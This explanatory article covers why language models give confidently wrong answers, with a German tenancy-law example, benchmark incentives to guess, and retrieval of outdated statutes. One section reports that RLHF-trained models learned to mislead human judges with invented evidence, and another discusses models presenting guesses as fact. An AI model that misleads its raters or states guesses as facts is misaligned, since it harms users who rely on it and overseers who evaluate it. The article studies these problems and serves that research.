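# Persuasive but wrong AI-generated text, and how it misleads readers

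## What confidently wrong text is, with one example taken apart

Large language models are computer programs that write text in response to requests. They power ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the summaries at the top of many web searches, and people use them to look up points of law, medical advice, news and research findings. Much of what they write is right, but some of it is wrong in ways that are hard to notice because the prose is polished, the argument is well organized, and references appear where a careful writer would put them.

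Such errors are commonly called hallucinations, meaning statements that a language model presents as fact but that are false or have no basis in its sources. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, uses "confabulation" for much the same thing and notes the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human traits to software. Crude cases may be getting rarer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, a news report of May 2026, describes what remains, which users tend to miss: plausible citations, mostly correct summaries and wrong answers in polished language.

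### A tenant's email

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested language models on German statutes that had changed. One question concerns a tenant, M, who receives an ordinary notice of termination from his landlord, V, on 10 February 2025. M cannot find another flat, and on 20 February he emails V an objection that sets out his hardship. V rejects it because it is not a hand-signed letter. The models had to say whether the objection was formally valid.

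According to Haufe, a German legal publisher, a tenant who objects can demand that the tenancy continue if ending it would be an unjustifiable hardship, and by statute a lack of suitable replacement housing counts as one. A landlord who still wants the tenant out must then sue for eviction, and a court weighs the two sides' interests.

The following answer is an illustration, not the output of an actual model. It applies the law as it stood in 2024:

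> M's objection is not formally valid. Under section 574b(1), first sentence, of the German Civil Code (BGB), a tenant must declare an objection to a termination in writing. Section 126(1) requires the person making a written declaration to sign the document by hand. Electronic form can replace written form under section 126(3), but section 126a then requires a qualified electronic signature, which an ordinary email lacks. A declaration that lacks the form prescribed by statute is void under section 125. V was therefore entitled to reject the email. M should send a hand-signed letter at once, since the objection must reach the landlord no later than two months before the tenancy ends.

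This is wrong. M's email was enough.

The change in the law is easy to miss. The Bundestag's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), an act to cut red tape that the German parliament adopted on 26 September 2024, has 74 articles on subjects ranging from hotel registration to hydrogen plants. Item 6 of article 14 replaces the word "schriftlich" (in writing) in section 574b with "in Textform" (in text form). The new wording has applied since 1 January 2025, as Haufe and the tenants' association Deutscher Mieterbund (2025) both confirm. Text form is much easier to satisfy. Section 126b of the Code requires a readable declaration, on a durable medium, that names the person making it, and an email qualifies.

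Nearly everything else in the illustration is correct. The sections it cites exist, and the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation of the Civil Code confirms the points about sections 125, 126 and 126a. The reasoning is also logically valid, because if the law still required written form, an ordinary email would not be enough and V would be right. If the dispute had taken place two months earlier, the conclusion would have been correct. One premise is out of date, and nothing in the text shows which one.

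The practical advice at the end makes the answer look even more careful. A tenant who reads the answer before the deadline loses only the cost of postage, but one who reads it afterwards may give up a flat he had the right to fight for.

### Five questions and four kinds of error

Marking the answer simply "wrong" would hide how much of it is sound. Prior and colleagues separately scored the conclusion, the reasoning, the choice of legal provisions, and whether the model had applied the right version of them. Five questions can help assess texts in general in a similar way, while also taking the reader into account.

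1. Does the source exist? Section 574b does.
2. Does the source contain what the text attributes to it? In the version of 2024, yes.
3. Is the source still in force, or still current? No, and here the tenancy answer fails. (In law the version that counts is usually the one in force on the date of the events, so an old dispute can call for an old version.)
4. Does the conclusion stay within the source? Yes. A rule about the form of objections can carry a conclusion about the form of M's objection. It could not carry the conclusion that M has to move out, and the answer stops short of that.
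5. Is the reader convinced? That depends on the reader as well as the text, and a reader can be convinced whatever the other answers are.

A fabricated citation refers to an invented source, such as a decision with a plausible name and docket number that no court ever issued. A misrepresented citation refers to a real source that does not contain the claim. For example, an answer might cite section 126b, the provision on text form, for a duty to sign by hand. An outdated source once supported the claim but no longer does. The tenancy answer has this fault because it relies on superseded law, a rule that parliament has since amended. The equivalent in case law is an overruled precedent, a past decision that a later court has declared to be no longer good law.

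A stretched figure is a real number used to claim more than it measured. Prior and colleagues mention a 2024 survey of 558 lawyers in Bavaria. Among those who already used AI tools or planned to, 73.1 percent named legal research as a use. Suppose a text turned this into "73 percent of German lawyers do their research with AI". The survey and the number would be real, but Bavaria is only one German state, the percentage leaves out lawyers with no plans to use AI, and some of those it covers had not started using it.

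One document can contain several of these faults. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks court decisions that deal with such errors. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT for research, lists ten fabricated decisions, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions. The entry for *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a Colorado case from November 2025, lists four fabricated decisions, four misrepresented ones and one repealed law.

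Rules for checking can be narrower than this. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions an American court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". Read literally, the rule covers whether an authority exists and what it says, but not whether it is still good law. A lawyer who checked the tenancy answer against a commentary from 2023 could therefore honestly certify its citations.

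### How a model arrives at the old rule

Nobody in this story set out to deceive M. NIST separates misinformation, which people produce or spread without meaning to mislead, from disinformation, which is intended to deceive or cause harm. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, instead uses "misinformation" for anything that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the motive. But Shao agrees that a hallucination can arise without human intent to deceive.

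This takes away one of the reader's ordinary defences, which is to ask who gains from a suspicious claim. The expired rule favours the landlord only by accident, and another expired rule could favour the tenant. People who do mean to deceive can also use language models. An innocent error can become disinformation too, as it would if V learned that the answer was out of date and forwarded it to M anyway.

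A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each possible next token given all the text so far, selects one (usually one of the more likely ones), adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of writing. NIST calls confabulation a natural result of this design, because output that approximates the statistical pattern of the training data can be accurate or inaccurate.

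The procedure doesn't include looking up section 574b unless someone adds a search step. In German legal writing up to 2024, the word "schriftlich" ("in writing") appears close to discussion of a tenant's objection, so a sentence ending in "in writing" is the likely one. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines" and not "truth engines". That seems a fair description of the procedure, though on many subjects the plausible continuation is also the true one. Shao notes that models are more reliable where the training data is extensive and experts agree. Tenancy law before the amendment was presumably such a subject, which partly explains why models state the old rule so fluently.

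A model's internal numbers stay fixed once training ends. The training cutoff is the last date the training data covers, though the data may include little about changes made shortly before it. Prior and colleagues set the cutoff at 1 November 2024 for their questions on recent amendments. That was five weeks after the Bundestag had passed the tenancy amendment and two months before it took effect. Training data up to that day could contain a few notices of the coming change among many pages with the old rule.

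The usual remedy is retrieval. When the user asks a question, software fetches documents from the web or a database, and the model writes its answer from them. The model can answer correctly if those documents include the current text of section 574b, but the search may return an outdated version. FAOLEX, a legal database of the United Nations, holds the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation of the Civil Code as it stood in August 2021. An answer based on that copy would repeat the old rule and link to an official translation as proof.

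### Support, accuracy and belief

A sentence is supported if the source it cites backs it, and accurate if it is true. It can be either one without the other. Shao reports that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary with source links that Google shows above its search results, presented it as fact that microscopic bees power computers. The source was an April Fool's joke that did make this claim, so the sentence was supported but false. The sentence "since January 2025 a German tenant may object to a termination by email" is true, but it would be unsupported if it cited section 126, which deals with handwritten signatures.

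The tenancy answer gives the section number but not the version of the Code. A reader who opens the current Code finds "in Textform" and catches the error within a minute, but one who opens an older commentary finds the old rule and takes the answer as confirmed. According to NIST, high-integrity information "creates reasonable expectations about when its validity may expire". A date beside the section number would have done much to set those expectations.

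Readers may or may not believe a confidently wrong text, and those who do may believe it through trust or persuasion. Trust is a reader's readiness to rely on a source before looking at the particular claim. Persuasion is the change that a particular text makes in what the reader believes. A tenant who has had ten good answers from a chatbot may trust it enough to accept the eleventh after reading its first sentence. A lawyer who distrusts chatbots may still be persuaded after following the steps from section 574b to section 125 and finding no gap.

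Readers may be misled because they trust AI too much or because the text itself is convincing. Axios raises the possibility that people will stop checking altogether once AI is accurate often enough, so better models could make this problem worse. NIST warns that a confident tone, together with invented reasoning or citations, may lead people to rely on an answer when they should not. Shao likewise suggests that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone make hallucinations credible, but calls this speculative and leaves it for experiments on belief to test.

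Confident wording would do less harm if it matched the chance of being right. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 in 100 of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. The tenancy answer contains no percentage, but "is not formally valid" and "therefore" express no doubt. A more careful version would have given the rule as of 2024 and warned that it might have changed. Another option is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. Prior and colleagues gave the two models they tested a set sentence for abstaining, but without retrieval, one model never used it on the questions about recent amendments. In most cases, they write, the models "confidently applied superseded provisions".

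## Why language models state guesses as facts

The model had a ready-made sentence for abstaining but never used it on the recent amendments, even though declining takes no knowledge of tenancy law. The way developers build these systems helps explain why. They first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. In the second stage, post-training, they adjust it to give useful and acceptable answers. Throughout, they compare versions by their scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. Both stages and the benchmarks can favor guessing over abstaining.

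### Facts without a pattern

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn. Models of this kind hardly ever misspell a word, because spelling follows patterns they can learn from examples, but they can't predict Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays.

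The paper turns this contrast into a theorem by comparing two tasks. One is to generate statements. The other is to classify them, that is, to look at a statement and label it valid or erroneous. The classification test consists half of valid statements drawn from the training text and half of errors picked at random from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let E be the number of plausible errors. If the model's probability for a statement is above 1/E, count that as a vote for "valid", and otherwise as a vote for "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

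error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. V/E is small whenever there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold with the share of the training text that those statements make up.

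The proof covers the two kinds of misclassification. Suppose the classifier accepts a false statement because its probability is above the threshold. That statement makes up 1/(2E) of the classification test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E, which is more than twice as much. Now suppose the classifier rejects true statements because their probabilities are too low, and these statements make up a tenth of the training text. A calibrated model must then also put about a tenth of its probability below the threshold. The true statements below the threshold are few and each gets very little probability, so nearly all of that tenth must go to false ones.

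Pretraining tends to keep δ, the calibration error, small. It minimizes a penalty for giving low probability to the text that actually occurs, and if δ were large, scaling the probabilities of the statements above the threshold up or down would reduce that penalty. The ordinary objective therefore produces a roughly calibrated model, which has to make errors wherever it cannot tell true statements from false ones. If a birthday is missing from the training data, there are 364 wrong dates and no clue to the right one. The misclassification rate is then close to one half, and doubling it gives an error rate close to 1.

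Nobody can count the facts missing from a dataset, but a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate the chance that the next fact will be new. That chance is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. The paper's best-known example applies this estimate to birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts some corrections, which lower it to about 18 percent for a calibrated model and 100 million training examples.

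In the theorem, the errors fall on facts that the model has never seen, not on facts it has seen once. The once-seen facts serve to estimate how many unseen facts there are. Capitals of countries appear many times in the data, and models rarely get them wrong.

The theorem assumes training text without any errors, so cleaning up the data would not be enough to prevent hallucination. But the assumption also means that the theorem does not explain cases like the old rule on tenants' objections, which was neither rare nor unseen and was correct when people wrote it down. *Innovation* (2026), a theory paper, notes that in the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything that the distribution of documents contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate only when it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, and a model that repeated an expired rule from an old commentary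 it was trained on would not be hallucinating.

Fabricated citations also fit this explanation poorly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe that people publicize their publications. Titles appear on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, so few should occur only once, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. They suggest that the fault could lie in how a neural network stores titles, which is less reliable than a database, but this is a conjecture, and they report no experiment that tests it. The 2025 paper gives a different example of a poor representation. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials. Such models receive the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1,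 which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D.

Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound applies to calibrated models like those produced by pretraining, and post-training can change those models.

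### What a guess is worth

Post-training reduces hallucination, but developers judge the result largely by benchmarks, and most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model that is 60 percent likely to be right earns 0.6 points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, even for a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

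Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

Their remedy is to charge for errors and to announce the charge in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t) points. With t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so the guess at 60 percent confidence now scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and abstaining wins. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2; the Nature version has 3.)

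| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Average score of a guess at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

For any confidence p, the average score of a guess is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which simplifies to (p−t)/(1−t). This is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters in practice. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, compares them on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent of the questions right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, but if each right answer earned one point and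 each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

The two models differ partly in how willing they are to guess. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the Nature paper and told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, the newer model's share of non-answers dropped from 63.2 to 1.5 percent. Its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent.

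They also tested whether accuracy scores discourage a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Errors went down for all four models, but so did accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have dropped the safeguard. With a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

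When the question stated the penalty, all four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, each model scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering. Changing a test's rules therefore isn't enough to make a model follow them well. That probably takes training that rewards calibrated confidence.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, and the experiment shows convincingly which methods an accuracy ranking would favour. But the claim that such rankings have made models guess more depends on developers choosing data, designs and finished models by their scores. That is plausible, and three of the four authors were at OpenAI and in a position to know, though blaming the whole field's tests also suits a developer. A direct test would train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often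 they guess, but the paper doesn't include one. The explanation doesn't require any intent to deceive, since a model can end up guessing simply because versions that guessed scored higher.

Giving a model access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better on average than leaving the answer blank. Many benchmarks also use a language model to grade answers, and Kalai and colleagues point to findings that these graders sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. When this happens, a wrong answer can score better if it looks thorough.

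### Training on approval

Human graders have similar weaknesses, and developers use their judgements to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Raters usually approve of correct answers, but busy raters also approve of answers that merely look correct, so training rewards both.

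Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to measure that gap. They trained two small models, each with about seven billion adjustable numbers. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available, which roughly imitated how people checked the programs.

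They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. They didn't tell the judges whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but it did change how often the judges approved them. The last two columns of the table show the share of wrong answers that people accepted, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

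| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. But the answers had changed. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong option might start by defending A and end up defending B. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was better chosen. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated dollar figures, and a judge commented, "Agree! statement and statistics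 indicate that the answer is correct." The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a judge wrote.

This once looked like strong evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it now looks weaker. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported several problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference. On the reading task, the reward model never received the story the questions were about, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model in training received only the beginning, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough to determine the answer. When they re-ran the original setup, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98 percent of the time. On the programming task, the setup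 cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with a newer model, which saw the full story and wrote some reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward rose with it. However, they re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human judges. The change of model also makes the result harder to interpret. In the original experiment, accuracy fell while the reward rose. When they gave the newer model the truncated stories, it learned little, but this pattern did not recur, so the missing text cannot explain the whole difference between the two experiments.

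The LessWrong version of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from the researchers whose work it critiques. They argue that truncation is common in popular training software, and that real raters don't have time to check a long article either. They stand by the word "unintended" but grant that where to draw the line is debatable.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of the 2024 paper. The human judges did accept more wrong answers after training. On the reading task, though, the reward model could not check any answer against the story, and the model being trained could seldom work out the right one. With the full story available, correct answers earned a higher reward than answers that only sounded correct, at least in the one setup that the critics re-ran. The programming result is stronger. Its reward came from running actual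 tests, most problem descriptions were complete, and the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws they found explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how much standard training leads models to do so. A rater who grades a legal answer without reading the statute is arguably in the same position as the reward model in the reading task, but how often this happens at AI companies is a separate question.

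The experiment also does not show an intent to deceive. Wen and colleagues use "unintended" to refer to the developers' intentions, and a higher reward for convincing arguments is enough to produce them. They also tried a probe, a small program that detects signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but theirs did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. This could mean that there was nothing like deliberate deception to find, or that the probe was designed to detect the wrong thing.

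*Machine Bullshit* (Liang et al., 2025) applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, speech produced without regard for whether it is true, to language models. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, but bullshit requires no wish to deceive, so the concept avoids the question of whether a model has one. The paper proposes a Bullshit Index to measure a model's indifference to truth, and distinguishes four forms of bullshit, namely empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Its tests include 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the problem significantly worse. Having the model reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular, and weasel words were the most common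 form on political topics.

Frankfurt's concept fits the tenancy answer fairly well, because the answer gives a rule that nobody checked and does nothing to conceal the amendment. But "indifference" in the index describes how a model's statements relate to the truth. A high index does not justify concluding that the model has any attitude towards truth.

### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that takes guessing into account. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and their questions test recall of facts in fields such as law, health, business and software. The benchmark reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, defines this rate as

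incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Its name could lead readers to mistake it for the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

A model can know a great deal and still have a high hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 5. Its hallucination rate is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. Another model gets 20 right and 4 wrong and declines 76, so its rate is 4 out of 80, or 5 percent. The rates differ because the second model declined nearly all the questions it didn't answer correctly, while the first declined only 5 of 20. When the models do answer, they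 are wrong about equally often, in 15 of 95 answers for the first and 4 of 24 for the second.

In the first edition, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at the high reasoning setting) tied for the highest accuracy at 39 percent, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 percent, respectively. GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers for every 39 right ones.

The rate still varied widely among leading models in late 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis put it at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, its figures were 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's current list shows the lowest rates for Argon and Carbon, at 4 percent each, with Carbon at medium effort. The amount of reasoning may therefore affect the rate, but October's new edition also dropped questions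 that had become too easy, so figures from different editions aren't exactly comparable.

The most accurate model on the list, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79 percent of the questions correctly at its maximum setting. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, the highest of any model. It therefore answers about 12 percent of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9 percent. This means that it gives a wrong answer to roughly 57 percent of the questions it doesn't get right, which is its hallucination rate.

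LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, ranks third from the bottom at 8 percent. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that a small model may recognize its limits more easily. For example, a model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to work out how far to rely on it. Jackson and colleagues see a use for models that have less knowledge but rarely present guesses as facts. If a model declines reliably, a system with search can use its refusals to decide which questions to look up.

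## How superseded statutes get into answers

A search only helps if it returns the version of the law that governs the case. A model can pick the wrong version in two opposite ways. In "post-cutoff staleness," Prior and colleagues' term for the error in the tenancy answer, a model applies an expired rule because the amendment came after its training cutoff. In "recency bias," it applies the newest rule to events that an older one governs.

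The reverse error, applying the current version of a law to an old dispute, is possible too. New statutes generally don't apply to earlier events, a principle called non-retroactivity, so the old version usually governs.

In one of Prior and colleagues' questions, a German police officer stops a motorist who smells of alcohol on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty. The order was unlawful. The rule that lets police order such samples themselves took effect on 24 August 2017, so a model that applies today's section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure reaches the wrong result even though it cites the right section. Newer training data would fix the tenancy answer but could make this error more likely.

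### How quickly the law changes

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compares the statutes cited in 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the text in force on 1 September 2026. Of these decisions, 50.7 percent cite at least one section that lawmakers have since amended or repealed. The share is 67 percent for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23 percent for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016. Age explains only part of this, since half of the cases from the 2010s had a cited section rewritten within five years.

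These figures overstate how often the legal answer changes, because many amendments only adjust the wording. Akarajaradwong and colleagues built 1,670 test cases from such decisions. In 759 of them, the cited law had been amended but not repealed, and the amendment changed the rule in 428 cases and only the wording in 331. They gave 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) the correct sections in either the old or the current version. With the current text, the models scored an average of 0.45 points lower out of 10 where the rule had changed, and no lower where only the wording had. Where lawmakers had repealed the section, the current code no longer contained it, and scores were 0.79 points lower. The averages are small partly because many models scored poorly even with the right text. The best model, Muse Glimmer 30B, lost 1.35 points on repealed law.

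Tests of legal knowledge also go out of date. An earlier benchmark by Akarajaradwong and colleagues used the statutes of 2024, and two years later 2.3 percent of the citations in its main part were outdated. One concerned the minimum age for marriage, so a model that gave the current rule could lose points. The team also examined 53 legal benchmarks and concluded that none grades a model on which version of the law it uses. That seems too strong, since their list includes the German benchmark by Prior and colleagues and the Chinese TALD-Bench, which both score the version.

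### German questions that depend on a date

Germany has no official machine-readable database of past consolidated statutes, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private website that records when each version was in force. A language model wrote 697 questions with answers from six German codes, and legal experts accepted 312 of them:

- 115 post-cutoff questions, such as the tenant's email, where the answer depends on an amendment newer than the models' training data.
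- 113 pre-amendment questions, such as the blood sample, where an older version of one provision governs.
- 84 multi-provision questions, where the answer combines several provisions and at least one applies in an older version. In one of them, an auditor's carelessness in March 2020 costs a company 1.2 million euros. The auditor owes only 1 million, because the cap did not rise to 1.5 million until later.

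The models answered from memory, with web search, or with one of two retrieval methods that filter statutes by date. Each table cell gives the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome, followed by the percentage with full marks for applying the right version of the statute.

| Model and questions | Memory | Web search | Date filter, table of contents | Date filter, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
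| ChatGPT-5.1, post-cutoff | 40 / 14 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 73 | 83 / 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, post-cutoff | 24 / 5 | 63 / 56 | 83 / 71 | 87 / 70 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, pre-amendment | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 48 | 73 / 56 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, multi-provision | 43 / 18 | 39 / 31 | 62 / 50 | 57 / 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-amendment | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 81 / 68 | 79 / 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, multi-provision | 26 / 10 | 64 / 58 | 79 / 67 | 74 / 52 |
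| DeepSeek v3.2, pre-amendment | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 44 / 47 | 50 / 48 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, multi-provision | 27 / 10 | 30 / 11 | 45 / 32 | 39 / 30 |

The outcome scores from memory overstate performance, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and guessing would get about half of those right. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome on 40 percent of the post-cutoff questions, but none of its answers earned full marks for reasoning.

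Another language model graded the answers. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, object that such a grader may share the bias it is supposed to measure. That is a fair concern, but this grader had a reference answer that experts had approved. A legal expert who independently scored 192 of the answers agreed closely with the grader, though less so on answers from memory and web search.

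Web search helped the two Claude models a lot, ChatGPT-5.1 and DeepSeek only a little, and ChatGPT-5.2 not at all on outcomes. The Claude and ChatGPT models chose whether to search and what to search for. On the pre-amendment questions, answers with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on a 0-to-1 scale when the events fell after October 2014 than when they were older. No other setting showed a significant gap. Prior and colleagues therefore suspect that the gap comes from the search results, which favor recent pages and so tend to contain the current statute. They describe their evidence for a bias within the models as mixed.

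The way a model searches also matters. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) found that legal search agents had a bias tied to their training cutoff, and describes one trained with reinforcement learning that did better. Over 112 training steps, its searches that mentioned a time rose from about 100 to over 250, although nobody had told it how to phrase its searches. Its temporal consistency improved by 58 to 80 percent.

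### Why similarity does not separate versions

Many retrieval systems search by similarity. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's.

This works well for finding the right topic but badly for finding the right version. The two versions of the tenancy provision differ in one phrase, so their numbers are almost the same. Cymbler and colleagues give the example of article 219 of the French tax code, which sets the corporate tax rate. The standard rate was 33⅓ percent in 2018, 31 in 2019, 28 in 2020, 26.5 in 2021 and 25 from 2022. The article number never changed, and successive versions of an article often differ only in a single figure. De Martim (2026) argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*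 that a provision is in force because of a formal act on a certain date, and that a measure of similarity contains no information about such acts.

Prior and colleagues deal with the date before they search for the topic:

1. A simple text pattern extracts the date of the facts from the question, for example 3 March 2017.
2. Software excludes every version that was not in force on that date.
3. The language model names the statute that applies, here the Code of Criminal Procedure.
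4. The system looks for the relevant sections among the remaining versions. One method takes the six passages most similar to the question, and the other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose.
5. The model receives the full text of those sections and writes its answer.

The two ways of finding sections did about equally well on the post-cutoff questions. Accuracy dropped substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for a subset of questions, so the filter seems to matter more than the search method.

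The French results support this. Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for 209 tax figures from particular dates. The models got 3.0 percent right from memory, 2.7 percent with the current text of the correct article, and 98.3 percent with a search that selected versions by date. The first two scores are low by design, because the team had dropped every question that any model answered from memory in four attempts, and the current text lacked the answer to 208 of the 209 questions. The third score shows that models can read an old figure correctly once they have the right version. The German cases also require legal reasoning, and the best result there was 87 percent.

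A date filter works only if someone has built a collection of complete, dated versions of the statutes. De Martim points out that an amending act typically states only the new wording, as the German act did in the tenancy example. To reconstruct a provision as it stood on a past date, an editor or a program has to apply every amendment up to that date in sequence. Language models are not yet reliable enough to do this alone. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Prior and others in which models produced an exact match in 50 percent of cases with a single amendment and 21 percent with a series of amendments. An exact match is a strict standard, so some of the failures may be harmless, but a wrong word in a merged statute could affect every answer that relies on it.

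### When an outdated document overturns a right answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that retrieving an outdated document often misleads models that would otherwise answer correctly. They collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the correct answer had changed. They asked each question without any documents and then again with one outdated document, and counted how often a model that had answered correctly no longer did.

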